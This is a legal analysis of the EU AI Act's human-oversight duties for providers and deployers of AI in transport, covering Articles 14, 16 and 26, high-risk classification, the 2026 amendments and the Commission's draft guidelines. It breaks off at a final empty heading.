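# Human oversight of AI in critical transport infrastructure under Article 16 of the EU AI Act

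## What Article 16 requires and how it leads to human oversight

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses and sets its strictest remaining requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include some road traffic management software. Article 16 lists what the providers of these systems must do. It requires human oversight by reference, without using the phrase in any of its twelve points. Point (a), as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16*, obliges providers to make their high-risk systems comply with "the requirements set out in Section 2". That section, in Chapter III of the Act, includes Article 14 on human oversight. Article 26 sets the duties of the organisation that uses the system.

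Articles 14, 16 and 26 together set out what the law expects when a traffic controller works beside an AI system. They will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include road traffic, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already regulates. Trains, cars and aircraft, however, will mostly meet the requirements through their own sector laws.

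### Provider, deployer and human operator

AGORA's *EU AI Act*, a plain-text copy of the 2024 law in an online archive of AI policy documents, gives the full definitions in Article 3. A provider is a company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a road authority or a railway company. The human operator is the person at the controls or console, whether a traffic controller, a driver or a remote supervisor.

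The Act has no special term for that person. It refers to "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", and uses "operator" for companies, including providers, deployers, importers and distributors. This causes a lot of confusion in transport, where an operator is usually somebody on shift. Articles 14, 16 and 26 put duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the individual. Other laws determine who pays for damage after a mistake.

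One organisation can be both a provider and a deployer. A city that commissions its own signal-control system and runs it under the city's name is both, and must meet all the obligations in Article 16. Under Article 25, a deployer can also become a provider later if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or repurposes an AI system that was not high-risk for a high-risk use. Traffic departments that adapt purchased software in-house could therefore become providers.

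Suppose a company sells a city an AI system for a road tunnel and the junctions around it. The system analyses camera images, detects stopped vehicles, closes lanes with overhead signs, and changes the traffic signals at the tunnel mouth to prevent queues inside. The company is the provider, the city's road authority is the deployer, and the controller on shift is the human operator. Assume too that the system counts as a "safety component", the condition for high-risk status in road traffic.

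### What Article 14 requires of the design

Paragraph 1 obliges the provider to design and develop the system, with appropriate interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must therefore plan for oversight at the design stage and cannot leave the city to add an interface after delivery.

The Act does not define "effectively". Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, argue that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, particularly if the provider justifies its choices after the fact. Standards bodies are still working on the problem. For now, effective oversight is a goal with no set detection rate, response time or maximum workload that a tunnel controller's desk must meet.

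Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in the system's intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act's definition of misuse covers use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. A fair example, which a provider should expect, is controllers muting an alarm because it keeps going off for no reason.

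The same paragraph particularly emphasises oversight where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements. This matches the order of steps in Article 9, on risk management. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system before sale against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. A provider whose detector often misses stopped lorries cannot fix this by writing in the manual that the controller will monitor the cameras.

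### Measures in the product and measures in the control room

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system before it goes on the market, where this is technically feasible. It can also identify measures that are suitable for the deployer to carry out, either instead of built-in measures or in addition to them.

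For the tunnel, built-in measures might include an alarm for a failed camera, a display that shows why the system closed a lane, and a control that returns the signals to the controller. Measures for the road authority might include a minimum number of controllers on the night shift, or an instruction to check the camera picture before reopening a lane. In both cases the provider has to identify the measure beforehand. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, so a city should be able to read, before it signs a contract, how many people the provider thinks it needs and what they must do.

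Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when it implements the oversight measures, but also obliges it to use the system in accordance with the instructions. These provisions can conflict. If the instructions call for one controller who only watches the tunnel, and the authority gives that controller forty junctions as well, it can hardly defend the decision as a matter of internal organisation. The authority's freedom will depend largely on how specific the provider's instructions are, though vague instructions also give it less help.

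### The five abilities

Paragraph 4 is the most concrete part of Article 14. The provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Point (a) requires that the controller be able to properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, including to detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. The controller does not need to know how the system's neural network works. For example, camera-based detection may work well at noon but badly when low sun shines straight into the tunnel mouth. A controller who knows this, and whose screen shows which cameras the glare is affecting, can check those lanes by eye.

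Point (b) concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. If the tunnel system has recommended the correct lane closure several hundred times in a row, the controller can easily confirm the next recommendation without looking at the picture. The Act requires that the controller be able to "remain aware" of this tendency, which is weaker than requiring the controller to resist it, and a provider could arguably satisfy the wording with a page in a training course. Langer and colleagues use almost exactly this case to show the limits of checklists, since an auditor can tick a box stating that staff know about over-reliance without learning whether they catch errors. A better design might show the controller the camera picture before the recommended closure.

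Under point (c), the controller must be able to interpret the output correctly. For example, the number 0.7 beside an alarm could be the system's confidence that a vehicle has stopped or the share of the lane that the vehicle blocks, and the right response depends on which it is. The provider must make the meaning clear, on the screen or in the instructions, and the Act mentions interpretation tools as one way to do so.

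Point (d) is the power to disregard, override or reverse an output, or to decide in a particular situation not to use the system. For example, the system may propose sending diverted traffic down a street that the fire brigade has just closed. The controller knows about the closure but the system has no data on it, so the controller must be able to keep the old signal plan. The design must also allow the authority to run the junctions by hand for a whole day, as it might prefer to do during a city marathon.

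Finally, point (e) requires that the person can intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Unlike most office software, traffic signals at a junction usually can't be made safe by switching them off, because dark signals are hazardous in heavy traffic. Transport providers therefore have to design what happens after a stop as carefully as the stop control. In the tunnel system, the control should hand the signals over to a fixed plan and keep closed lanes closed until somebody has looked at them.

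All five points concern what the person is able to do, so the provider does not have to guarantee that a given controller will notice a fault. Article 14 also does not specify how quickly the person must be able to act, although in a tunnel they may have only a few seconds.

### In the loop and on the loop

People who write about oversight often distinguish two arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person decides. The tunnel system would propose closing lane two and wait for the controller to confirm. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The tunnel system would close the lane at once, and the controller could reopen it or take over.

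Article 14 uses neither phrase and does not prescribe either arrangement. Its provision on automation bias refers to systems that give recommendations for decisions by people, which fits a human in the loop. The stop control makes most sense for a system that is already acting. Because paragraph 3 ties the measures to risk, autonomy and context, a provider can defend either arrangement or use both in one product. For example, a system could require confirmation before it reopens a lane but close one immediately.

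Article 14 requires human confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition at a distance. Under paragraph 5, a deployer may not act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately verified it. These systems are listed in point 1(a) of Annex III and road traffic is in point 2, so nothing in Article 14 obliges a traffic centre to have even one person confirm an action before the system takes it. A metro company with lawful face recognition on its platforms might have to follow the two-person rule for face matches, but not for its signalling.

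The European Commission, the EU's executive, issued draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems in May 2026. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) reports the Commission's position that a system stays in the high-risk class whether or not a person takes part in its decisions. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* explains that this is because a person's involvement cannot change the purpose and area for which a system is meant. Human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems, and companies cannot use it to avoid that classification.

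### What the deployer must do

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act doesn't define these four terms, but their practical meaning in a control room is fairly clear. Competence and training let the controller recognise that the system is misreading the low sun. Authority means that the controller may close the tunnel without first phoning a manager. A deployer that reprimands staff for every override has not given them that authority, however good their training. Support can be a second controller at peak hours, an engineer on call, or enough relief that nobody has to watch screens all night.

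The deployer also has to:

- use the system in accordance with the provider's instructions;
- make sure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative, which for a road authority means looking after its own cameras and road sensors;
- monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, pass information back to the provider;
- keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

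Monitoring can lead to suspension. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the rules) without undue delay, and stop using the system. Suspending a hiring tool is inconvenient, but a road authority that switches off its tunnel control system needs another way to run the tunnel ready at once, and staff who remember how to use it. Article 26 does not require deployers to rehearse a suspension, so a careful authority will want a tested fallback in its contract with the provider.

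The Act also has a general duty on "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Article 4 originally obliged providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a softer duty to take measures to "support the development" of literacy, and added that organisations need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Lawmakers said they made the change because of the burden on businesses, especially smaller firms. Providers and deployers still have a duty of their own, although, as the law firm Cooley notes, the change is a shift towards the Commission and the member states supporting organisations.

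The change matters less for oversight in transport than it may seem, because the amending regulation did not change Article 26(2). Once that article applies, a city that puts an untrained person in charge of the tunnel system cannot use the softer literacy rule as a defence. A planner in the same city who uses a chatbot to draft letters comes under Article 4 only.

### Other Article 16 duties that support oversight

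Several more of the twelve points help to keep oversight working after the sale. Article 16(c) requires a quality management system, which is a set of written policies and procedures with contents prescribed by Article 17. They include testing before, during and after development, a system for collecting information about products in use, procedures for reporting serious incidents, and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff. If controllers in three cities keep overriding the same recommendation, the provider should find out through the quality management system.

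The provider must keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system's operation. For road traffic, however, the Act does not specify individual fields, so it does not expressly require a record of when an alarm reached the controller's screen and when the controller responded. A provider would be wise to include that record, because investigators would want it after a collision.

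When a provider has reason to think that its system does not conform to the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. Weak oversight design can trigger this duty as readily as a software fault. If the stop control leaves the signals dark, the system does not conform to Article 14, even if its detection works perfectly. Under Article 16(k), the provider must also demonstrate conformity on a reasoned request from a national authority, which for oversight means showing why the design allows people to supervise the system effectively.

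### Fines and incident reports

Article 99 sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breach of a provider's obligations under Article 16 or a deployer's under Article 26. Article 14 is not on the list of finable provisions, but a provider that sells a system nobody can properly oversee can be fined for breaching Article 16(a). For a supplier with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies, so a firm with a turnover of €40 million risks at most €1.2 million. The 2026 amendments extended this rule to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies.

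Fines are less certain for the many transport deployers that are public bodies, because each member state decides whether and to what extent public authorities can be fined. The same control-room lapse could therefore bring a city a large fine in one country and none in another.

Article 73, in the text that AGORA reproduces, sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A provider must ordinarily report to the market surveillance authority within 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days when a person has died. It is two days for "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure", and the provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the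 authorities. During its investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

The two-day rule applies only to disruption that is both serious and irreversible. On an ordinary reading, a tunnel closure that ends after six hours would not qualify, even if it caused long queues. Article 73(9) narrows the rule further. If a provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights. Some suppliers of critical infrastructure may therefore report a disruption under a different law, with a different deadline.

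### How the text developed

The Act's idea of oversight predates the Act. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published its non-binding *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which listed human agency and oversight first among seven requirements. The group distinguished between a human in the loop, a human on the loop and a human in command, who decides whether and how to use a system. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle, which the group considered neither possible nor desirable in many cases. This view is a clear precedent for the Act, which generally does not require a human to confirm each action.

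The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft of Article 14 already listed five abilities that overseers needed, but the first was more demanding than in the adopted text. Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) quotes the draft as requiring overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, so that they could detect and address signs of anomalies "as soon as possible". The adopted Act requires them to "properly understand" the relevant capacities and limitations, and it omits "as soon as possible". Probably no provider could have delivered full understanding of a machine-learning system. The removal of the reference to speed is harder to welcome in transport, where a correct intervention can easily come too late.

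*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), which tested the draft Act against problems in public services, objected that it gave little emphasis to the responsibilities of human overseers. Article 26(2) of the final text partly addresses this by requiring deployers to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties are the real improvement on the draft. The draft already listed five abilities, although *EU AI Act human oversight*, an online guide to the law, presents the final text's list of five as an advance.

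The Council, which represents the member states, settled its negotiating position in December 2022, and the European Parliament followed in June 2023. According to European Sources Online, the two reached an informal agreement in December 2023 and signed the Act on 13 June 2024, and the Official Journal published it on 12 July. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with most of the rules for high-risk systems due to apply two years later.

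The European Union's amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed these rules because the technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were not ready. The start moved by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, for Annex III systems, and by twelve months, to 2 August 2028, for systems in regulated products. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14, 16 or 26, but it added Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines, which should help deployers work out what "necessary support" means. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already produced its own guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

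### Systems already in use

Traffic-control equipment stays in service for a long time, so how the Act treats existing systems matters as much as when it starts to apply. Under the general rule in Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant start date only once its design changes significantly after that date. *Recital 177*, in the explanatory part of the Act, treats a significant change as essentially the same as a "substantial modification". This is roughly a change that the provider's original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. An update that let the tunnel system close lanes by itself, rather than only recommend closures, would probably qualify.

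Article 111(2) also requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities to take the necessary steps to comply "in any case" by 2 August 2030. This requirement directly follows the exemption for older systems, which supports reading it as a final date for systems that the exemption would otherwise protect indefinitely. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including public authority compliance deadline for legacy high-risk AI systems* reads it this way, and the last sentence of *Recital 177* justifies the date as an exception "in light of public accountability". A road authority that buys a newly designed system in 2028 should therefore expect it to comply from the first day. Cooley instead presents the date as an extended deadline for public-sector systems and as one of the changes made in 2026, although it was already in the 2024 Act.

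| AI system | When Articles 14, 16 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| New high-risk system for road traffic (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| New high-risk system in a regulated product (Annex I) | 2 August 2028, with most vehicles, trains and aircraft under their own sector laws |
| Existing system for a public authority | After a significant design change, and by 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other existing system | Only after a significant design change |

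According to the recitals of the 2026 regulation, the exemption for existing systems applies by type and model. If a provider lawfully placed one unit on the market before the start date, it may keep selling units of the same model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A city could therefore install an older model in 2029 and have until August 2030 to make it comply. Unless the system also counted as one intended for public authorities, a private motorway company that bought the same model would have no deadline and could run it for decades without the oversight measures that Article 14 requires.

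## Which transport systems the duties cover

Article 16 applies to the provider of a transport AI system only if the Act classes that system as high-risk. Even then, the article does not apply directly to AI in most cars, trains and aircraft.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(2), it is high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, calls the other way, under Article 6(1), the "product safety route". It applies if the system is a safety component of a product, or itself a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, and that product is required to undergo an independent, or "third-party", conformity assessment. The tunnel system described above would be high-risk under Annex III, and a train's automatic driving system under Annex I. A fault in either system could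 kill people, but their providers have very different duties.

### Road traffic in Annex III

Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not mention railways, aviation or shipping. *AI Act*, an overview page on the European Commission's website, describes the category more broadly as critical infrastructures "(e.g. transport)", so a port or railway company that relied on it would look for its duties in the wrong annex.

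The list is exhaustive, but the Commission can extend it by delegated act, a form of secondary law that the Parliament and the Council can block. Critical infrastructure is already one of the annex's eight areas, so the Commission could add rail or waterway traffic if it found the risk at least as great as for the uses already listed. It has not done so. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission concluded in its first review, published on 22 May 2026, that Annex III needed no immediate changes.

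### The amended definition of a safety component

Both routes depend on the term "safety component". The 2024 definition covered components that fulfil a safety function and components whose failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept both kinds and specified that a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property.

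The same regulation added two paragraphs to Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Paragraph 1b limits that exclusion by treating a system as a safety component if its failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety. Software sold to shorten queues at junctions is therefore a safety component if a fault in it could cause a collision. Paragraph 1b does not mention property, so it may not apply where a fault could damage a road surface but hurt nobody.

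An AI system can qualify as a safety component because of its purpose or because of the danger if it fails. The provider controls only the purpose, which it states in the instructions, the technical documentation and the sales material. In draft guidelines on product safety components, the European Commission gives the example of lane assistance in a car. The manufacturer may offer it as a comfort feature, but it is still a safety component if a failure could steer the car into a collision. An AI system that monitors a train's speed limits and prevents derailments qualifies by its purpose alone. The Commission counts missed detections, false alarms, late outputs and gradual drift as possible failures, provided that the danger is more than theoretical.

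### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May 2026, after the Act's 2 February deadline for the final guidelines. The consultation was due to end on 23 June, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), but the Commission extended it to 23 July, according to a timeline by the law firm Arendt.

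The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the main official developments up to 24 November, including a new draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, but no final classification guidelines. The May draft therefore remains the most detailed official reading of Article 6, although it predates the amended definition. It is not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what the Act means. The draft still matters in practice because, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, national market surveillance authorities are expected to follow the guidelines.

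For critical infrastructure, the European Commission would treat an AI system as a safety component only if it performs one of six safety functions:

- monitoring and detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm or damage;
- detecting a need for maintenance or inspection, where neglect may directly put the infrastructure and people at risk;
- preventing physical harm or damage, for example by blocking a start-up after abnormal behaviour;
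- controlling or limiting possible harm or damage, for example by adjusting how the infrastructure works;
- mitigating the consequences, for example by triggering a safe stop;
- controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function.

Every function on the list except supervising another safety system involves the "physical integrity" of the infrastructure. The Commission excludes systems that merely support, inform, organise or optimise, and systems used only for cybersecurity.

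Under the draft, anyone classifying a system should also consider whether a redundant or backup system directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. In the tunnel, a separate conventional detector that closes the lane whenever the AI misses a stopped lorry would count against high-risk status. This gives providers a good reason to build independent protection, but it also means that a system can leave the high-risk class because of a backup that nobody has tested under the Act. The quality of the backup therefore deserves as much attention as whether one exists.

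A human controller does not seem to count as this kind of backup. The draft refers to a backup "system", and the Commission's view is that human involvement does not change the classification. The provider therefore cannot take the tunnel system out of the high-risk class by adding a confirmation button.

### The limit to critical entities

In the Commission's view, point 2 applies only if the system's user is an organisation that a member state has identified as a critical entity. This condition is easy to miss in the Act itself. Member states identify critical entities under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, Directive (EU) 2022/2557, which aims to keep essential services running through disasters, attacks and other disruptions. They look for organisations that provide an essential service and at which an incident would cause significant disruption.

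For road traffic, the possible critical entities are road authorities that control traffic and operators of intelligent transport systems, which are digital systems for managing traffic and informing road users. The category excludes public bodies for which traffic management is not an essential part of their general activity, so a small municipality with few traffic signals may never qualify. If two cities bought the same signal-control software and only one had been identified by its government as a critical entity, only that city would be using a high-risk system.

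The legal basis for this limit is open to dispute. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the directive, where the term means assets, equipment, networks or systems that are necessary for an essential service. That definition does not itself require a government to have identified the organisation running the infrastructure. Point 2 also puts the word "critical" before "digital infrastructure" but not before "road traffic", although its heading is "Critical infrastructure". The Commission's reading gives authorities a definite list to work from, but a court could reasonably find that the Act applies more widely.

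The limit also creates a practical problem for providers. They must classify a system before they put it on the market, but they may not know whether a customer is a critical entity, because the customer may have security reasons to keep that confidential. The Commission answers that a provider may meet the high-risk requirements whoever the customer is, and that a critical entity can demand compliance in its contract without disclosing its status. That is sensible commercial advice, but it doesn't settle whether the provider is legally obliged to comply. The draft is inconsistent on this point. It refers in one place to systems "used by" a critical entity and in another to systems "intended to be used by" one. A company that markets signal control to road authorities in general can hardly claim that it did not intend critical ones to use it, so it would be safest to build for Article 14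 from the start.

### Where the draft's examples do not fit

The requirement to protect physical integrity fits some road examples far better than others. It suits a system that recognises heavy loads on weak bridges, because the bridge could collapse. A detector for stopped vehicles in a tunnel does not fit, because it protects approaching motorists more than the tunnel. Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that protect the physical integrity of critical infrastructure "or the health and safety of persons and property". The amended definition also refers to persons and property, and does not require the infrastructure to be at risk. In its traffic-light example, the Commission has to argue that adjusting the signals protects the physical integrity of the "road traffic management system", although the obvious concern is the safety of people crossing the junction.

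A more serious problem is that, under the draft guidelines, a system in critical infrastructure is a safety component "only if" it performs one of the six listed functions. The Act's definition also includes a failure test, which covers any component whose failure endangers people. Paragraph 1b now makes such a system a safety component even if its purpose is efficiency. Because that paragraph applies to the whole regulation, the final guidelines should restore the failure test for road traffic.

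The omission explains an odd example. The Commission classes as high-risk a real-time translation tool that transport staff use between the control centre and drivers, or between drivers and passengers. Such a tool mainly provides information, which the draft elsewhere treats as a reason for exclusion, and it does not protect a road or a tunnel. The classification is defensible under the Act's failure test, because a mistranslated evacuation order could injure somebody, but it is hard to derive from the six functions.

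Predictive maintenance raises a similar conflict. The list of safety functions includes detecting worn parts that need replacement, yet the Commission excludes a predictive maintenance system for roads because it "merely helps prevent failures" and is one precaution among several. But prevention is what the amended definition means by a safety function. The list and the exclusion are compatible only if the other precautions would catch whatever the software misses. That is less likely if a provider sells the software as a way to cut manual inspections, in which case the same code could well become a safety component.

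The Commission also excludes an analytics platform partly because "Traffic systems can function without it". But it includes the bridge system, which it compares to an emergency button, while noting that nobody needs it to manage bridges. Recital 55 supports including the bridge system, because it describes safety components as systems that are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. The fact that traffic can run without the analytics platform is therefore not a good reason to exclude it. The better reason is that the platform does not itself change the signals and, in the Commission's description, its failure would not lead directly to harm.

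The draft's electricity examples contain the most important inconsistency for human oversight. One of the Commission's high-risk examples is a system that detects anomalies in grid data and supports decisions on critical functions such as a shutdown. The Commission excludes a system that warns the control room of impending outages, because that system doesn't act by itself and only adds to the options of the person in charge. Yet both systems inform a human decision. If providers applied the reasoning about outages to roads, a tunnel system that closed lanes by itself would be high-risk, but one that only recommended closures could fall outside the class. The provider could then avoid the oversight requirement by putting a human in the loop, which is the result the Commission says it wants to avoid.

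The Commission adds that a false warning of an outage would not cause an outage. Here it overlooks missed warnings, which its own guidance on products lists among the failures to consider. A controller who relies on the tunnel alarm may not be watching the camera when a lorry stops and the alarm fails to sound. Under the amended definition, a stopped-vehicle alarm should be a safety component whether or not it closes the lane, because its purpose is to prevent collisions.

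Finally, the draft excludes components designed solely to prevent damage that third parties cause. Read literally, this could exclude much road safety equipment, since drivers cause most collisions. The Commission's own bridge example involves an overweight vehicle driven by a third party. The exclusion probably targets something else, such as damage arising through online intermediaries, but the Commission needs to make this clear in the final guidelines. It should also clarify the definition of road traffic as "surface roads excluding waterways", which does not clearly include road tunnels, although nobody is likely to use it to exclude them.

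### The Article 6(3) exemption

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that does not pose a significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task; it improves the result of a completed human activity; it detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result; or it prepares for an assessment. In a traffic centre, the exemption might cover a tool that corrects the spelling in a controller's finished incident report. The exemption never covers a system that profiles individuals, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their behaviour or reliability.

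Human involvement can matter here only as evidence of the task the system performs. If a controller has already decided to reopen a lane and the software only formats the notice, the controller's role helps show that the software's task is minor. But a software recommendation to reopen the lane does not become a preparatory task just because a controller must approve it.

The exemption will probably have little effect on road safety systems. A tool with a narrow procedural task is unlikely to be a safety component, and a component that prevents collisions is unlikely to meet any of the four conditions. The Commission likewise considers that no exemption applies to a fire alarm control system in a cloud computing centre, because the system prevents direct damage and injury. A provider also cannot gain the exemption by splitting a product into modules that each seem harmless. The Commission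 assesses a camera module, a risk score and a lane-closure module as one system if they jointly influence a high-risk decision. A genuinely separate module that has no material influence on the outcome can still qualify for the exemption.

The provider makes the assessment itself, documents it before the system goes on the market, and enters the system in an EU database. National authorities may request the document. The 2026 regulation removed items from the database entry, including the provider's short summary of its reasons. Outsiders can still see which condition the provider relies on, but will find it harder to judge whether the claim is plausible.

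### Cars, trains, aircraft and ships

Annex I divides product laws into two sections. Section A includes laws on lifts, radio equipment, recreational craft and cableway installations. If an AI system is a safety component of one of these products and the product requires third-party assessment, Article 16 applies directly. An AI system that controls a cable car's emergency brake could come under the full set of provider duties. But the Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that identify where a Section A law already gives equal or better protection. Those acts may limit specific requirements of the AI Act, including Article 14, as long as they do not reduce overall protection.

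Section B of Annex I lists the laws on road vehicles, railways, civil aviation and marine equipment, and since 2026 also the law on machinery. Under Article 2(2), most of the Act does not apply to high-risk systems in products covered by these laws. The provisions that still apply are Article 6(1) on classification, a new Article 60a on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112. The provisions on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) apply only once sector law has incorporated the AI requirements. A train-driving system can therefore be high-risk under Article 6(1) even though neither Article 16 nor Article 26 applies to it.

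Articles 102 to 109 of the AI Act each amend one sector law so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 into account when it adopts certain detailed rules on AI.

| Article of the AI Act | Law it amends | What the law covers |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | Regulation (EC) No 300/2008 | Civil aviation security, including screening equipment |
| 103 | Regulation (EU) No 167/2013 | Agricultural and forestry vehicles |
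| 104 | Regulation (EU) No 168/2013 | Motorcycles and other light vehicles |
| 105 | Directive 2014/90/EU | Equipment on board ships |
| 106 | Directive (EU) 2016/797 | Interoperability of the EU rail system |
| 107 | Regulation (EU) 2018/858 | Approval of cars, vans, lorries and buses |
| 108 | Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 | Civil aviation safety |
| 109 | Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 | Vehicle safety, including automated vehicles |

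Article 14 is in Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15), so when the Commission writes technical rules for an AI system in a train, it must consider whether people can monitor and stop that system. Articles 16 and 26 are in Section 3, so the amending articles do not require it to consider the provider's duty to correct a faulty product or the railway company's duty to give overseers training and authority. Rail and aviation law have their own rules on certification, staff licences and safety management. These may achieve as much or more, but any such duty comes from those laws, not Article 16.

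"Taken into account" is also a fairly weak instruction. The Commission has to consider the oversight requirement, but it can adapt it to the sector and has no deadline. In the recitals of the 2026 regulation, lawmakers say only that the sector laws will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". They were stricter about machinery, which the same regulation moved from Section A to Section B. For machinery, the Commission must add rules that reflect Section 2 as well as the AI Act's provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Those rules must apply by 2 August 2028. An automated crane in a container port counts as machinery, so it may face clearer AI duties than a ship in the same port.

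Article 108 originally added the instruction only to the aviation regulation's provisions on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The 2026 regulation also corrected this omission by extending the instruction to Articles 27, 31, 32, 36, 39, 50 and 53 of the aviation regulation, which concern aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. The extension matters for oversight because rules on crews and controllers determine how people work with a system once it is in use, though the recitals describe the change as a technical correction. The Commission must now consider Article 14 when it writes such rules for AI safety components. The change does not apply Article 16 to aviation, and according to the recitals it should not interfere with the sector's existing authorities and approval procedures.

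Member states can allow real-world tests of AI in Section B products under Article 60a if they adopt a framework with safeguards and notify the Commission of it. These tests are meant to check a system against Articles 8 to 15, so they could produce practical evidence about oversight before the sector rules exist. According to Uuk, the Commission briefed national representatives on testing frameworks for autonomous vehicles on 18 November 2026.

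### Six systems classified

The table is based on the amended Act, and on the Commission's draft where it is consistent with the law. The "yes" entries for road systems depend on the Commission being right about critical entities.

| System | Route | High-risk? | Does Article 16 apply directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-light control | Annex III, point 2 | Yes, for a critical entity | Yes |
| Traffic analytics platform | Annex III, point 2 | No, if it only analyses flow and its failure would not endanger people | No |
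| Heavy-load detection on bridges | Annex III, point 2 | Yes, for a critical entity | Yes |
| Predictive road maintenance | Annex III, point 2 | No in the draft's example, but doubtful if other inspections depend on it | Only if high-risk |
| Train-driving system | Article 6(1), Annex I, Section B | Yes, on railways under the EU directive | No, rail law applies |
| Air traffic control aid | Article 6(1), Annex I, Section B | Yes, if it is a safety component and needs third-party assessment | No, aviation law applies |

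Traffic-light control is harder to classify than it appears in the table. Signal controllers commonly include a separate monitor that prevents conflicting green lights, and under the draft's approach this backup could be a reason not to class the AI as high-risk. The Commission nevertheless gives AI control of traffic lights as an example of a high-risk system, without discussing such a monitor. The example is probably a better guide than the general approach, because the monitor will not necessarily stop the AI from choosing timings that make a queue back up into a tunnel.

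The draft has no air traffic control example. A tool that predicts when two aircraft will come too close has a clear safety function, and its failure could also mislead the controller. A tool that only forecasts next month's staffing needs would normally have neither feature. Sequencing aids, which suggest the order in which aircraft should land, fall between the two. The failure test applies to such an aid if a bad sequence could reduce the distance between aircraft to an unsafe level, even though the provider may describe it as an efficiency tool.

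### Reasons for the narrow scope

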